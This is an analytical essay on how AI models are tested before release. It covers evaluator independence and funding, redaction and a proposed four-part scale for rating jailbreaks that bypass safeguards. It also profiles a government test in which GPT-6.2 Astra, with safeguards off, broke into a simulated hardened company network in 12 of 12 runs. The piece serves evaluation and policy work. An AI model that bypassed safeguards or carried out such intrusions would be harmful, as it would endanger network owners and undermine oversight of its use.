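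Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice. The controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came only ten days after the order, and the limited release of GPT-5.6 followed. After seeing this, a developer may not feel free to refuse a voluntary test or ignore the government's response to the test result. The two cases involved some of the most advanced models of the time, but they don't establish a settled system.

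In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration would not disclose details of the arrangement. Officials have good reason to keep working attacks secret. But outsiders who don't know which tests the government uses, or what result would lead it to restrict a model, can't tell whether officials are overstating or understating what the models can do. The UK institute's December report shows that a government can publish its test conditions and results for a dangerous ability without revealing how to carry out an attack.

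Pre-release testing can make a profile more accurate by giving testers time with the right version. But if release depends on the result, testing can also distort the profile, because the developer benefits when testers fail to draw out the model's full abilities, and officials benefit from keeping their standard vague. Publishing the standard before testing and a short account of each result afterward would reduce both problems. Anthropic has called for regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers, though it has an interest in predictable rules, as would any company that had just lost access to its own product.

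### Independence, confidentiality, cost and speed

Critics doubt that evaluators can be independent of the companies that give them access. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

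METR's record is evidence against part of this criticism. METR publicly objected to the wording of Anthropic's August report, so its ties haven't kept it from publishing unwelcome findings. But its access can still be revoked, and only a law or a binding contract could fix that.

Paying an evaluator creates a similar problem when the money comes from the developer being evaluated. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting company Accenture to evaluate it, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI for its pilot beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. A legislature could require developers to pay into a common fund and have someone else choose the evaluator.

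Confidentiality can leave readers with conclusions they can't check. In its November assessment, METR said some of Anthropic's redactions were hard to describe without revealing what METR had agreed to leave out. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Redactions don't always matter so much. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR said that, except where noted, no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions. One compromise is to let a few officials read the full evidence under secrecy rules while the public gets the result, the test conditions and a statement of how much the redactions matter.

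Evaluation costs vary enormously. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years on building evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). A school board buying weapons scanners needs to spend far less. It could ask who designed the vendor's test and have staff carry a few dozen test items through the scanner. Buyers of the same product could share the cost of a larger test.

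Speed is a harder problem, because a good test can take longer than a developer is willing to wait. The UK institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days, from 10 to 13 November, and published its results on 1 December, about two weeks after the launch. A 30-day window before release is long enough to run an existing test but too short to build a new range or run a laboratory trial with beginners, so testers have to prepare before the model arrives. When they can't, listing a capability as "not yet tested" in a provisional profile is more accurate than guessing whether the model has it.

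### A severity scale for bypassed safeguards

The dispute over Fable 5 showed that companies and officials had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. On 30 June Anthropic, a party to the dispute, proposed a scale with four criteria. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The bypass could greatly speed up even experts |
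| Breadth | It works only for narrow targets | It works for many targets or techniques |
| Ease of use in an attack | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already widely known and online |

The scale can correct both overestimates and underestimates of a bypass. An official who assumes that any bypass unlocks everything the model can do would have to consider how much it adds and how many tasks it works for, and a developer that dismisses one as minor would have to say how easily an attacker could find and use it.

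In the June case, Anthropic found in its own tests that weaker models could produce the same results, which implies a low score for capability gain. The public evidence isn't enough to determine the other three scores. Someone other than the developer should do the scoring, because the developer benefits from a low total.

Anthropic hasn't yet explained how to combine the scores, and adding them could mislead. Suppose each criterion runs from 0 to 3. A bypass that adds nothing to existing tools but is broad, easy to use and well known would score 0 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 9. One that gives attackers a major new ability but is somewhat narrower and harder to use and find might score 3 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 8, so the harmless bypass would rank as more severe. Reporting the four scores separately avoids this, as does counting the other three only when a bypass adds capability.

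The scores also need dates. A bypass that unlocks a unique ability in June may add nothing by December if an open model can do the same, and a bypass that took an expert to find may by then be widely shared online.

### A profile of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) provides most of what a reviewer needs for a one-page profile. Constantin and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) adds details about the runs. The table below adds an upper bound, an uncertainty calculation and an expiry date to the institute's findings.

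| Entry | Breaking into a company network |
|---|---|
| Systems | GPT-6 Astra and a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Tester and dates | UK AI Security Institute; GPT-6.2 Astra tested 10–13 November 2026; results published 1 December |
| Task | Break into Zero Energy, a simulated, hardened network with no deliberately planted way in, without human help |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 successes in 12 runs; median 15.4 hours and $168 |
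| GPT-6 Astra | 11 successes in 11 completed runs; median 42.6 hours and $429; an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth |
| Comparison | GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run |
| Safeguards | Off |
| Active defenders | None |
| Setup error | Gave extra access at the start |
| Lower bound | Both models can reliably break into this network under these conditions |
| Upper bound | Both may be able to break into some real company networks with active defenders; this test can't confirm it or rule it out |
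| Uncertainty | GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network could be as low as about 78%; results on other networks could differ much more |
| Not measured | The public products with safeguards on; uplift for human attackers |
| Expires | 1 March 2027, or sooner if OpenAI releases a new version or someone tests the models against active defenders |

The 78% is calculated the same way as before. A model that succeeded 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 independent runs (0.78^12). But the runs all used one network, Zero Energy, so they show how reliably the model can break into that network and provide much less evidence about how it would do on others.

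The three conditions need separate entries because they affect the result in different ways. With the safeguards off, the test measured the model rather than the public product. The lack of defenders removed an obstacle that many real attackers would face. The setup error made the network easier than the institute intended, so the result isn't a reliable lower bound on the model's performance on the network as designed. Repeating the 12 runs without the error would show how much it mattered, and would cost about $2,000 in model usage at the median price. The error can't explain why the newer models succeeded where GPT-5.6 Sol failed if Sol had the same extra access.

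The upper bound is deliberately vague because no result here shows how the models would cope with a security team trying to stop them. GPT-6 Astra solved none of Irregular's Elite challenges, which is some reason not to set the bound too high. But the institute saw both models form hypotheses, run experiments and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges. A model that can do this might also adapt to a defender.

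The institute said its results support OpenAI's view that both models meet the Critical threshold. Under OpenAI's definition, a model meets that threshold if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is mainly evidence of the second ability. A reporter who cited it as proof that the models can break into real power stations would misstate what it tested.

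The headline "AI can now hack any company for $50" would mislead readers. The $50 is the estimated cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, less than a third of the median cost, and the test used one simulated network without defenders, not real companies. The public product also has safeguards that the tested version didn't. Constantin's actual headline was much better, but its "five hours" was also the time for the fastest run, about a third of the median.

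The headline "AI 'hacker' needed a setup mistake to beat a practice network" would understate the result. The setup mistake gave the models extra access, but nobody has shown they needed it. The headline also leaves out that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run and that the network was the hardest the institute had built. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) avoided both problems by answering "Yes, in a test setting" and giving the number of successes and all three conditions in its first paragraph.
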